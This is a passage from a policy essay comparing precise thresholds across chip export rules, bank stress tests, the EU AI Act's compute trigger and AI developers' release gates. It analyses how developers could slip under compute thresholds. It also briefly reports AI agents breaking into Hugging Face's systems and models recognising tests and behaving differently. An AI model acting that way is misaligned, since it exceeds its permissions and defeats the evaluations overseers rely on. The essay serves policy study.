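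The H20 is harder to classify. Nvidia gave up about 85% of the H100's computing performance, a real reduction in the ability that the thresholds measured. The rule partly worked if its aim was to slow training, but it missed a lot if the aim was to limit China's use of AI more broadly. The distinction between training and use also became less clear after 2023, because reasoning models do more computation when they answer, and developers use the output of running models to train new ones. A chip that complied with the rule's purpose when Nvidia designed it could therefore defeat that purpose two years later.

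There is also a good argument that export thresholds are meant to let companies design chips up to the limit. A government that wanted to stop all sales could ban them. A government that sets a threshold instead lets companies sell any chip below it, and the revenue helps fund their research.

### Would a vaguer rule have worked better?

A vague rule might have forbidden the sale of any chip that would "substantially help" China to train frontier models. Nvidia could not have designed a chip to fall 1.3% below that standard. It would probably have asked officials for a ruling before selling the H800, and they could have considered memory bandwidth without first writing it into a formula.

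But the 2022 rule failed because it covered only chips that met both conditions, not because it was precise. Nvidia escaped it by changing whichever feature was easier to give up. An equally precise rule with only the limit of 4,800 on computing performance would have covered the A800 and H800 from the beginning.

Precision also makes a rule easier to use, as Kaplow argued. The law firm Baker McKenzie said the 2023 measure gave clear, objective criteria for calculating a chip's score. An exporter can calculate the score before spending years on a design, and a customs official can check it.

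With her warning, Raimondo tried to combine a precise threshold with a vague threat. A company that believed the threat would have kept its chips further below the threshold. The long delay before the government restricted the H20 shows that such a threat achieves little if officials don't act on it. The reversals of 2025 show another problem with relying on officials' discretion, because a company that can change an official's mind may find lobbying cheaper than redesigning a chip.

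Discretion is most defensible here as a backstop. The government can tell a company in writing that a particular product needs a licence even if the product is below the published limits, as it did with the H20. This lets a regulator correct a bad measure without waiting for a full revision of the rule. Companies can still place their next product just under the new limit, as the firms in the simulation by He did when the regulator moved the limit.

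### How a stress test sets a bank's capital

The Federal Reserve builds each year's stress test around a hypothetical recession. In the 2026 scenario, which applied to 32 banks, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39% (Federal Reserve, 2026).

The Fed feeds the scenario and each bank's data into 21 models, which project the bank's losses, income and capital over nine quarters. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses, because it comes from shareholders rather than depositors or lenders. Regulators express it as a percentage of the bank's assets, weighted by risk. The Fed assumes that the bank doesn't shrink, so a bank can't pass by planning to stop lending in a crisis.

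Since 2020, the result has determined part of each bank's capital requirement, known as the stress capital buffer:

buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio + one year's planned dividends

Suppose a bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets and a capital ratio of 12%. In the test, its ratio falls to 8.7%, and its planned dividends equal 0.5% of those assets. Its buffer is 12 − 8.7 + 0.5 = 3.8%, which is above the 2.5% floor for every bank in the system. The bank adds this buffer to its basic minimum of 4.5% and must hold at least 8.3%, or more if it is one of the largest banks. If the Fed's models had projected losses that lowered the ratio by one more percentage point, the bank would have needed another $5 billion of capital.

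### What the Fed revealed and what it withheld

The stress test was always partly public. From 2013, the Fed published its approach to designing scenarios, and from 2019 it described the structure of its models and listed the main variables in each. It also published loss rates for some hypothetical portfolios. It did not publish the full equations and coefficients, so a bank couldn't calculate its own result.

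The test's timing also gave some protection against gaming. The Fed announced the year's scenario by 15 February but applied it mainly to each bank's balance sheet as of the previous 31 December, so a bank that saw a harsh assumption about office buildings was too late to sell its office loans.

The Fed worried that full disclosure would make the test a poor guide to how banks would cope with a shock they hadn't foreseen, according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*. Michael Barr, a Fed governor and former vice chair for supervision, made the same case in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), describing full transparency as "the equivalent of handing out the questions to the test in advance".

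The banks' two main complaints were about due process and volatile requirements. A US agency normally has to publish a draft of a binding rule and respond to comments. The stress test set a binding requirement, sometimes worth billions of dollars to a single bank, but the public had never had the chance to comment on the full models behind it. The banks also objected that a new scenario or a revised model could change a bank's buffer even if its business had barely changed.

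Uncertainty made the banks more cautious. Barr recounts that under the pre-2020 test, large banks complained that unpredictability led them to plan smaller payments to shareholders and hold more capital. This fits Leitner and Williams's model, in which secrecy makes banks careful, sometimes too careful. The extra capital is a benefit to someone worried about a banking crisis, but the banks argue that it reduces lending.

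### The lawsuit and the proposal to publish

In December 2024, the Fed announced that it would make stress test results less volatile and seek comment on its models and scenarios. Bank trade associations sued it the same month. Barr said the announcement was partly an attempt to anticipate the lawsuit. Michelle Bowman, who later became vice chair for supervision and supported the changes, complained that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

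The Federal Reserve published its plan in October 2025 after a 6–1 vote, with Barr dissenting. *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) proposed that the Fed publish full documentation of the models every year. The Fed would also ask for comments on each year's scenarios and on any material change to the models, and respond to those comments before making the change.

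The Fed argued that disclosure would make the test fairer and more credible, help banks plan their lending, and let investors judge a bank's risks more accurately. Outside experts could also find mistakes. This had already happened to some extent without full disclosure, when Goldman Sachs's successful appeal against its 2024 result drew attention to how the Fed modelled the bank's revenue.

The Fed acknowledged that banks would find it easier to arrange their assets to reduce their capital requirements. Banks might also copy the Fed's models and neglect their own, which would expose the whole industry to anything the Fed had overlooked. The Fed concluded that the benefits justified these risks, but it did not estimate how much gaming would increase.

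The Fed also proposed changing the test dates to limit gaming. Moving the balance-sheet date from 31 December to 30 September would let it publish scenarios for comment while still testing assets that banks could no longer change. For trading portfolios, the Fed would choose a date from the previous year rather than from a five-month window, so a bank that wanted to look safe on the test date would have to look safe for much longer.

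One drawback of the earlier date is that the test would use balance sheets three months older. The earlier date also can't stop a bank from adapting to the models over several years. If the published equations are too lenient on one kind of loan, a bank can make more of those loans well before the next September.

### Barr's dissent

Gaming was one of ten objections Barr set out in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). He was at least as worried that the stress test models would stop changing, because every material revision would have to go through a long public process while banks kept inventing new products.

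He also expected the comments to push capital requirements down. A bank has good reason to complain about a model that overstates its losses and no reason to report one that understates them. Academics and consumer groups can comment too, but they have less money at stake and know less about the banks' portfolios. Even if the Fed responded fairly to every comment, the test could become easier each year.

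Barr thought this had already begun. He calculated that the proposed models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 and 2025 tests, or roughly $115 billion across the banks. The Fed expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of this. Barr doubted the offset would last, because the revenue model would rely partly on the banks' own estimates and so reward optimistic ones.

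Predictability alone could also lead banks to hold less capital. Suppose a bank must hold 10% but keeps 11.5% because it doesn't know what next year's test will require. If it could calculate that requirement, it might keep only 10.5%. It would meet the requirement in both cases, but in the second it would enter a recession with less capital to absorb losses.

Finally, Barr objected that the Fed published the models before receiving comments on whether it should. If the comments had shown that publication was too harmful, the Fed could not have made the models secret again.

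### Did banks game the parts they knew?

Barr's best example is the "macro hedge", a short-term contract that some banks began using in the late 2010s. It paid out if the economy fell into a deep recession like the one in the Fed's scenario. Investors thought such a recession very unlikely, so the contracts were cheap.

A bank can buy short-term protection that improves its test result much more than its safety. Suppose it pays $20 million for a three-month contract that would pay out $1 billion in a crash. If it holds the contract on the test date, its projected losses fall by $1 billion. But in a real recession that develops over two years, the contract would expire early on, and replacing it would cost far more than $20 million because a crash would then seem likely.

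Barr reported that these hedges reduced projected losses by billions of dollars at some banks, and that supervisors eventually dealt with them. He gave no data and named no banks, and he was arguing against disclosure at the time. But he had been in charge of bank supervision, so he was in a position to know. The banks did not need the equations to game the test, because they knew the scenario would involve a deep recession. This weakens the case that secrecy was protecting the test, but the hedges also suggest that banks would find more such tricks with the full models.

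Barr and the Fed both pointed to an older case. Before the financial crisis, a separate federal regulator ran a stress test that set capital requirements for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large companies that back American mortgages. Both needed a government rescue in 2008. *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2013) described the test as fully disclosed and a spectacular failure.

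Flaws in the test, more than gaming, were the cause. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, a later version of the paper, found that the regulator never updated its model of 30-year fixed-rate mortgages while the rule was in force. Frame and colleagues also found that the house-price scenario was not severe enough. This supports Barr's fear that a published test will become outdated much more than his fear that banks will exploit it. But this is only one case, and the regulator could have disclosed its model and still updated it.

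### What the Fed made final in 2026

In February 2026, the Fed first voted to keep the existing buffers until 2027, so that it could calculate new ones with models that the public had commented on. Bowman argued that this would give the Fed a chance to correct any deficiencies. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, dissented because the banks' requirements would no longer reflect their current risks. He saw the freeze as an early example of the stagnation he had predicted.

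On 30 September 2026, the Fed adopted the final rules by another 6–1 vote (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The rules are largely the same as the proposals. The Fed will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models, and the rules set out which models it will use in 2027.

Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks each year, and the Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. This should make narrow hedges less useful. A contract that pays out only when interest rates fall, for example, does nothing for a bank if its larger loss comes from a shock in which rates rise.

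From 2028, the Fed will also average each bank's two most recent results. It expects the changes to reduce the year-to-year volatility of capital requirements by about half without materially changing the total. Averaging alone could plausibly account for that reduction. If R is a bank's result in a given year, the change in its averaged result is

(R this year − R two years ago) ÷ 2

Without averaging, the change is this year's result minus last year's. With a two-year average, it is half the difference between this year's result and the result from two years ago. If the results vary randomly around a stable level, the two differences are about the same size on average, so averaging halves the typical change. But when a bank becomes riskier, only half of the increase shows up in the first year.

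Two large trade groups, the Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association, welcomed the rules as more accurate and better for planning, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. Barr again warned that the test would lose credibility. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the campaign group Better Markets, argued that the Fed should stop using the test to set capital requirements and instead use it to look for weaknesses.

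Barr had proposed something similar in 2025. He would have set the buffers through ordinary public rules, high enough to replace what the tests had required, and kept the stress test as a flexible, partly secret exercise. He argued that the Fed would not legally have to publish the models, because the test would no longer set a binding requirement. Capital requirements would fit individual banks less closely, though the Fed could still impose a special requirement on a particular bank in exceptional cases.

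### A public line and a hidden test

The Fed faced legal pressure because its stress tests were both secret and binding. Nvidia could always work out whether it needed a licence, so it had no similar complaint about the export limits. A government that used a confidential test to block the release of an AI model could expect the same challenge that the Fed faced, and might have to reveal the test or make it advisory. One option, following Barr's proposal, is to set the binding requirement through public rules and use secret tests to find what those rules miss. But a company has less reason to fear a test that carries no automatic penalty, and the Danish hospital trial suggests that inspections may reveal little when nothing depends on them.

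In both cases, companies exploited something the measure left out. The 2022 chip rule allowed exports of a powerful processor if its connection to other chips was slow, and the stress test gave banks credit for hedges without checking whether they could afford to renew them. The banks did this even though the test's equations were secret, and the chip rule could have prevented it while still setting precise limits.

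The regulators differ most in how fast they can respond. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its 2023 rule in October and put it into force in November, before the 60-day public comment period ended. Even so, Nvidia had about a year to sell the A800. The Fed has now committed to publishing its models and taking comments before any material change, which gives banks more time to find a weakness and makes it harder for the Fed to fix it quickly. AI capability thresholds could have the same problem if a law required regulators to publish the tests in full and consult for months before changing them, because developers release new models several times a year.

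## How AI developers have behaved near legal triggers and their own release gates

AI laws use training compute, much as the chip rules used processing speed, because companies can calculate it in advance and officials can check it. Under a safety framework, by contrast, the company writes the threshold, usually runs the test, and can change both. There is little evidence so far that companies have dodged the legal triggers, but they have loosened their own rules, in one case about a week before the rule first applied.

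### How the EU counts training compute

A model that passes the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", so its developer must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which operations count toward the threshold. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

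For many large language models, a developer can estimate compute from the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations after training on about 16.7 trillion tokens. The developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware. A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed would perform 10^25 operations in about 23 days.

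Several counting rules make the threshold harder to avoid. A developer that generates 100 synthetic training examples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. A developer that merges several models must count the compute for each one. Every operation counts equally regardless of numerical precision, so switching to low-precision arithmetic doesn't lower the total. The developer must also estimate the total before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold.

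A developer can argue that its model is less capable than the compute suggests, but it must supply the evidence. It can't avoid the classification by citing its safeguards, because the Commission treats those as part of managing the risk.

### One model, two owners

Suppose a company trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later gives it another 3 × 10^24. The Commission treats everything a company does to a model after the start of the main training run as work on the same model, so the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 10% over the threshold. The company can't avoid this by calling the result a new model or hiring a contractor for the second stage, since work on the company's behalf counts too.

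Now suppose an unrelated company takes the base model and adds the 3 × 10^24 itself. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the "provider" responsible for the result if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A third of 8 × 10^24 is about 2.7 × 10^24, so the second company becomes the provider.

It is less clear whether the modified model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Under the guidelines, a modified model inherits this status if the original had it, but here the original was below the threshold. Under another passage, a developer who builds on existing weights (a trained model's parameter values) must count the compute that went into them. The total would then again be 1.1 × 10^25, and the second company would have to notify the Commission. This seems the better reading, though the section on modifiers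 doesn't cover the case and a company could dispute it.

A slightly smaller addition exposes a gap. If the extra training takes 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, still over the threshold. The original company would have to notify the Commission if it did this work itself. But an unrelated company would have used only 31% of the original compute, so it normally wouldn't become the provider, and the original company isn't responsible for what a stranger does to its model. The result could be a model above the threshold that nobody has to report. If B is the compute behind the base model, this can happen when

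B + B/3 > 10^25, which means B > 7.5 × 10^24

The gap therefore affects only base models between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25. It is also less useful than it looks, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or risk.

### Designation and enforcement

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 therefore can't be sure of escaping the extra duties. Like the US government's letter about Nvidia's H20 chip, this power is a backstop for cases that a measure misses. The Act's criteria for designation include the model's size, its benchmark results and its number of users. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission,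 proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model.

The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A July 2026 amendment postponed other parts of the Act but not the duties for these models, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

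Designation takes expertise, and the Commission has little to spare. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. However, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities for 2026, but ranked work on the systemic-risk criteria lower. That ranking is unfortunate, because clear criteria would help the Commission deal with a dangerous model just below the threshold.

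The Commission also has to find out how much compute a developer actually used. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) discusses comparing estimates of the same training run, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. If a developer's formula gives 9 × 10^24 operations but its chips were busy long enough to perform twice that, the developer should have to explain the difference. Smaller discrepancies may be honest. The guidelines allow an error of 30%, so a developer could report 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25.

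### Compute and revenue in US state law

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, has two triggers. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, which is ten times the EU figure. The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two figures and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

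The revenue trigger exempts small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A research company that raised billions from investors and sold nothing could train the world's most capable model without becoming a "large" developer. A fast-growing company would become large only in the year after its sales passed the limit. The rule does count affiliates' revenue, so a company can't avoid the trigger by splitting in two, a tactic some French firms may have used to stay under 50 employees.

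Few companies are likely to limit their sales to avoid this trigger. A developer with $490 million in revenue would have little reason to turn away $20 million of business to avoid publishing a framework, especially when California caps fines at $1 million per violation.

### Predicted ways around a compute threshold

Before the EU's guidelines came out, several researchers had predicted how developers would avoid compute thresholds. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) looked for ways developers could save money by following the letter of the AI Act while defeating its purpose. They expected some developers to build smaller models that perform as well as large ones, and thought others might spread training across so many devices that nobody could easily add up the compute.

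In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimated how much training compute four methods could save developers. The table lists their estimates alongside the Commission's later guidelines.

| Route | Estimated effect | Treatment under the EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy fine-tuning | Performance about 2% better once fine-tuning reaches 14.4% of the original compute | Counts if the same company does it |
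| Reusing a model to train another, mainly by distillation | Up to 10 times less training compute | The first model's training doesn't count |
| Enlarging a trained model | 20–76% less training compute | Compute behind the original weights counts |
| Letting the model compute for longer when it answers | About 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more per answer | Doesn't count |

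These savings are rough, because Pistillo and Villalobos took them from experiments that weren't designed to measure them.

Distillation looks like the widest gap. Suppose a company trains a large "teacher" model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and never sells it in Europe. It then uses 1 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private training data with the teacher and 6 × 10^24 to train a smaller "student" on that data. Only the last two figures count, so the student's total is 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, although the student may be nearly as capable as the teacher.

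Harned described this manoeuvre in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* but doubted that it would always succeed, because the AI Act also allows officials to classify a model by its measured capabilities. Under the guidelines, the Commission may also treat the student and teacher as the same model if the company makes the student by modifying the teacher. The teacher may also count as placed on the EU market even if the company doesn't sell it, since this can include using a model for internal processes that are essential to a product. Neither passage in the guidelines clearly covers a student trained from scratch.

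Longer computation at the time of use is harder to deal with, because nobody knows during training how much computation a user will later pay for. Spending 100 times as much on every answer would ruin a company whose chatbot has millions of users, but a criminal group with one difficult problem might pay that much, and so might a company using the model for its own research.

In another of Harned's examples, researchers had six openly available models improve on one another's answers, and the combination beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a test of general chat. The guidelines count the compute behind weights that a developer merges, but these models stayed separate, so a developer could argue that each model's compute should be counted separately. However, the result does not show whether combining models makes them better at dangerous tasks.

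Avoiding a threshold also makes sense only if complying would cost the developer more. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some AI products. Harned cites an estimate that a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs $7–10 million, so compliance might add roughly 5% to the cost of that run and less than 1% to the cost of one ten times larger. The duties for the riskiest models may cost more, but a leading developer would give up far more by keeping its best model small.

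### Does less compute mean a weaker model?

Heim and Koessler gave the main reply to these worries about gaming in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that a developer that cuts its training compute to stay below a threshold will usually end up with a less capable and less dangerous model.

This reply is strongest when the cut is large. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's prediction error falls slowly and regularly as compute rises:

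error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Under this formula, cutting compute from 5 × 10^25 to 10^25 increases the error by about 8%, which could be enough to drop a developer's model out of the leading group. Cutting it from 1.1 × 10^25 to 9.9 × 10^24 increases the error by only about 0.5%. A company whose model would slightly exceed the threshold can therefore stay below it with almost no loss in performance, but the model will be about as risky as it would have been.

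The formula also assumes that training methods stay the same. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP using an eighth of the compute, or 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek's V3 fell below the EU threshold, though it performed about as well as leading American models in DeepSeek's tests. It has 37 billion parameters active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek had strong reasons to limit compute that had nothing to do with European law, including its limited supply of chips.

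Better methods also help the companies that spend the most, so the most capable models still tend to use the most compute. Whether Heim and Koessler's reply holds therefore depends on the threshold's purpose. Compute remains a reasonable way to find the leading models of the moment, provided lawmakers raise the threshold as training runs grow. To catch every model that can help someone build a weapon, they would have to keep lowering it, because models need less compute each year to gain that ability. A fixed threshold gradually fails at both, because it covers more models that are no longer at the frontier and misses more dangerous models that were trained efficiently.

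The AI Act mostly has the first aim, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler, like the Frontier Model Forum, recommended using compute as a first filter.

### No evidence yet of bunching

No published study seems to have found AI models bunching just below a compute threshold. Yew and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was little documentation of companies avoiding the AI Act in any of the ways their paper described. They supported their predictions mostly with examples from other fields.

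The absence of evidence for bunching doesn't mean much, because it would be very hard to detect. Dee and colleagues studied 1.6 million exams, while Pistillo and Villalobos counted only about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. Many developers don't publish their compute, and outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of two or more. Even the official reports have a 30% margin of error, which would blur a cluster at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

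A developer may also use less compute for ordinary commercial reasons. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, probably because later stages of training had become a better use of money. A company that cut compute to avoid a law could give the same explanation.

Bunching just below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP is most likely among companies somewhat behind the leaders. The leading companies train far above the threshold and can't get under it without falling behind, but a smaller company planning a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could avoid a lot of paperwork by stopping early.

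### Declaring that a model has crossed

The record is fuller for developers' own gates. These are the main declarations and revisions by OpenAI and Anthropic since 2025:

| Date | Company | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without them |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | Narrowed its ASL-3 security standard |
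| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic | Applied ASL-3 to a model for the first time, as a precaution |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Removed its pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Declared GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity |

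OpenAI and Anthropic have each applied stronger safeguards to a model without establishing that it needed them. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for its user, could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for its High capability level anyway. Anthropic applied ASL-3, its package of stronger safeguards against misuse and theft, to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. A developer that wanted only to avoid its own rules would have tested these models lightly and reported that they were below the threshold.

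These declarations are evidence against the simplest version of the claim that thresholds invite gaming, because safeguards cost money and annoy customers by blocking some harmless requests. When OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, it also restricted the model's full hacking abilities, which were valuable, to a small group of testers.

But the declarations were less of a sacrifice than they might seem. In every case in the table, the company had prepared safeguards that it considered adequate, so it could declare the crossing and still release the model. A precautionary rating can even be easier than proving that a model is below a threshold, which may take a long study with human volunteers. A reputation for building powerful models can also help sales. A harder test is whether a company will declare a crossing when its safeguards aren't ready and it would have to stop. OpenAI's decision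 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest example, though the company cited its safety standards, not a crossed threshold.

Outsiders can count only the models that companies declared to be over a threshold, so the evidence also leaves out any that companies should have declared but didn't.

Declaring that a model has crossed a threshold can also lead to a dispute about which safeguards are required. After OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had left out safeguards that its framework required at the High level to guard against the model acting on its own. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards applied only when a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy. A declaration therefore does less for safety if the company also decides which safeguards it triggers.

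### Rules that changed as they began to matter

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard specifies which attackers the company must be able to stop from stealing a model. The earlier version included Anthropic's own employees. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the standard first applied to a released model, Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can obtain lasting access to the systems that handle the model's weights.

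Anthropic described the change as a clarification of the standard's scope, and said it would work on the threat from sophisticated insiders as it prepared for the next level, ASL-4. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, argued that the change weakened the standard substantially, because the exclusion might cover many of the company's technical staff. The timing also troubled him. It is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic would have failed the old standard, since a company preparing to apply a standard for the first time is likely to notice which parts are unclear or impractical.

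OpenAI's 2025 clause on rivals relies on a marginal-risk argument that if criminals can already get the same dangerous help from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's safeguards prevent little harm while inconveniencing its customers. Critics saw the clause as the start of a race to the bottom, in which the least careful company sets everyone's standard. The clause requires OpenAI's safeguards to stay better than the rival's, which slows such a race but doesn't stop it, since each company could settle for safeguards only slightly better than those of the company below it. Anthropic had included a similar exception in its own policy in 2024, with a promise to press the US government for regulation if it ever used the exception.

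Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge, in place since 2023, to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Under the new version of its policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for improving its safeguards.

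Anthropic gave two main reasons. It argued that if careful companies paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research. It also said tests had often failed to settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, a laboratory study of how much AI helped people took so long that more capable models had been released before it finished.

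Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, thought the change was understandable but worried that danger could now build up gradually without any single moment triggering an alarm. Others objected that the pledge had been the main reason to trust the policy. Anthropic removed the pledge as competition was making it expensive to stop, which is when a promise to stop matters most.

### Does a rigid gate help rivals?

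Anthropic's first reason is that a pause by a single company achieves little, because others carry on, and that it makes the world less safe. The second claim needs much more evidence than the first, as an example with invented numbers can show.

Suppose a company's model has a 2% chance of contributing to a disaster if released now, and 0.5% if the company waits for better safeguards. A rival's model has a 3% chance either way. Waiting reduces the combined risk from about 5% to about 3.5%, so the rival's existence alone doesn't make waiting harmful. Waiting would do harm overall only if it raised the risk from the rival by more than 1.5 percentage points, which might happen if the rival won the company's customers and spent the money on a more dangerous successor.

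Waiting helps less if the two risks overlap. When criminals can use either model, blocking one may only send them to the other, and the true reduction might be 0.1 points instead of 1.5. This is the strongest argument for OpenAI's clause, but it applies only to misuse. If a company's own agents break into other organisations' computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July 2026, a rival's carelessness does not reduce the harm. A clause that relaxes safeguards because of rivals makes little sense for that kind of risk.

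How much a company loses by pausing also depends on its lead. A company six months ahead can take a three-month delay and still be first, while a company one month ahead can't. This partly supports Anthropic's new rule, which ties its willingness to pause to its lead. But the rule is weakest when the race is close, which may be when companies most need to pause. A company also has to judge its own lead, which it can easily underestimate when it has a lot to lose by pausing.

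Publishing the gate also lets rivals prepare to win over the company's customers and staff when it stops. A secret commitment to stop would delay the company just as much without giving rivals that chance. But publication also allows companies to promise to stop if their competitors do. Such a promise is credible only if they can all see where the others' gates are and whether anyone has passed one.

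There is very little evidence on how much pausing would hurt a developer's competitive position. Anthropic grew quickly while its pause pledge was in force, so the pledge itself didn't ruin the company. But the pledge never led to a publicly announced pause, so we can't infer from that growth how much a pause would have hurt Anthropic.

A gate that binds every company removes much of the disadvantage of pausing alone. In September 2026, seven months after Anthropic dropped its own pledge, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reported that he wanted an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety, because competition law may treat an agreement among rivals to delay products as collusion. Dropping the pledge and calling for a joint slowdown are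 consistent if Anthropic's objection was to pausing alone. A waiver has its own risks, since a few large companies could use safety talks to keep out smaller ones. A law needs no agreement between companies, but it doesn't bind developers that operate entirely outside its reach.

### Revising a gate in public

Outsiders can learn more when a company revises a release gate in public than when it games the gate. If a company deliberately tests a model badly, the public receives a false report and thinks the gate is working. When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, customers, employees and legislators could read the new policy, compare it with the old one and respond. The change did not make the company's reports on its models' abilities less accurate.

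A public revision can still do harm if the new gate lets through a risk that the old one would have stopped. Removing the pause pledge could do this in future. OpenAI's clause would do so only if the company uses it and is wrong about the marginal risk. The effect of Anthropic's security change depends on whether the company met the old standard in May 2025, which outsiders don't know.

A release gate that a company could never revise would also be risky. Companies wrote their 2023 policies knowing little about how models would develop, and some of the thresholds turned out to be hard to test. A company stuck with a bad rule would have more reason to run weak tests or interpret the results generously, which outsiders would find harder to detect than a revised policy.

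California's law requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state can fine a developer for failing to follow its own framework, but a developer that loosens the framework first only has to publish and justify the change. A company that expects to miss its own standard therefore has a reason to lower it beforehand. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by delaying when looser terms take effect. With a 30-day delay, Anthropic's narrower security standard would not have applied when it released Claude Opus 4.

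## Public AI benchmarks, and models that recognise a test

Outsiders can rarely see how a developer measured a model against the developer's own threshold. They can see much more of what happens with public benchmarks, the published tests of coding, maths and general knowledge that developers use to compare and advertise their models. Some benchmark scores overstate what a model can do, though the size of the error varies a lot between models. A separate problem is that newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then behave differently.

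### Choosing which version to publish

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a leaderboard based on public votes. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores. If one model is D points ahead of another, its predicted chance of winning a vote between them is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, while a lead of 11 points means winning about 52%.

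*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests and found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model and published a score only for the version they released. Between January and March 2025, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard, Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none.

A company can raise its benchmark score by testing many versions of a model and keeping the best result, even if the versions are identical. Suppose it submits ten identical copies, and each score has a random error of about 10 points. The highest score will be about 15 points too high. If the versions differ, the company gains more by picking the best one.

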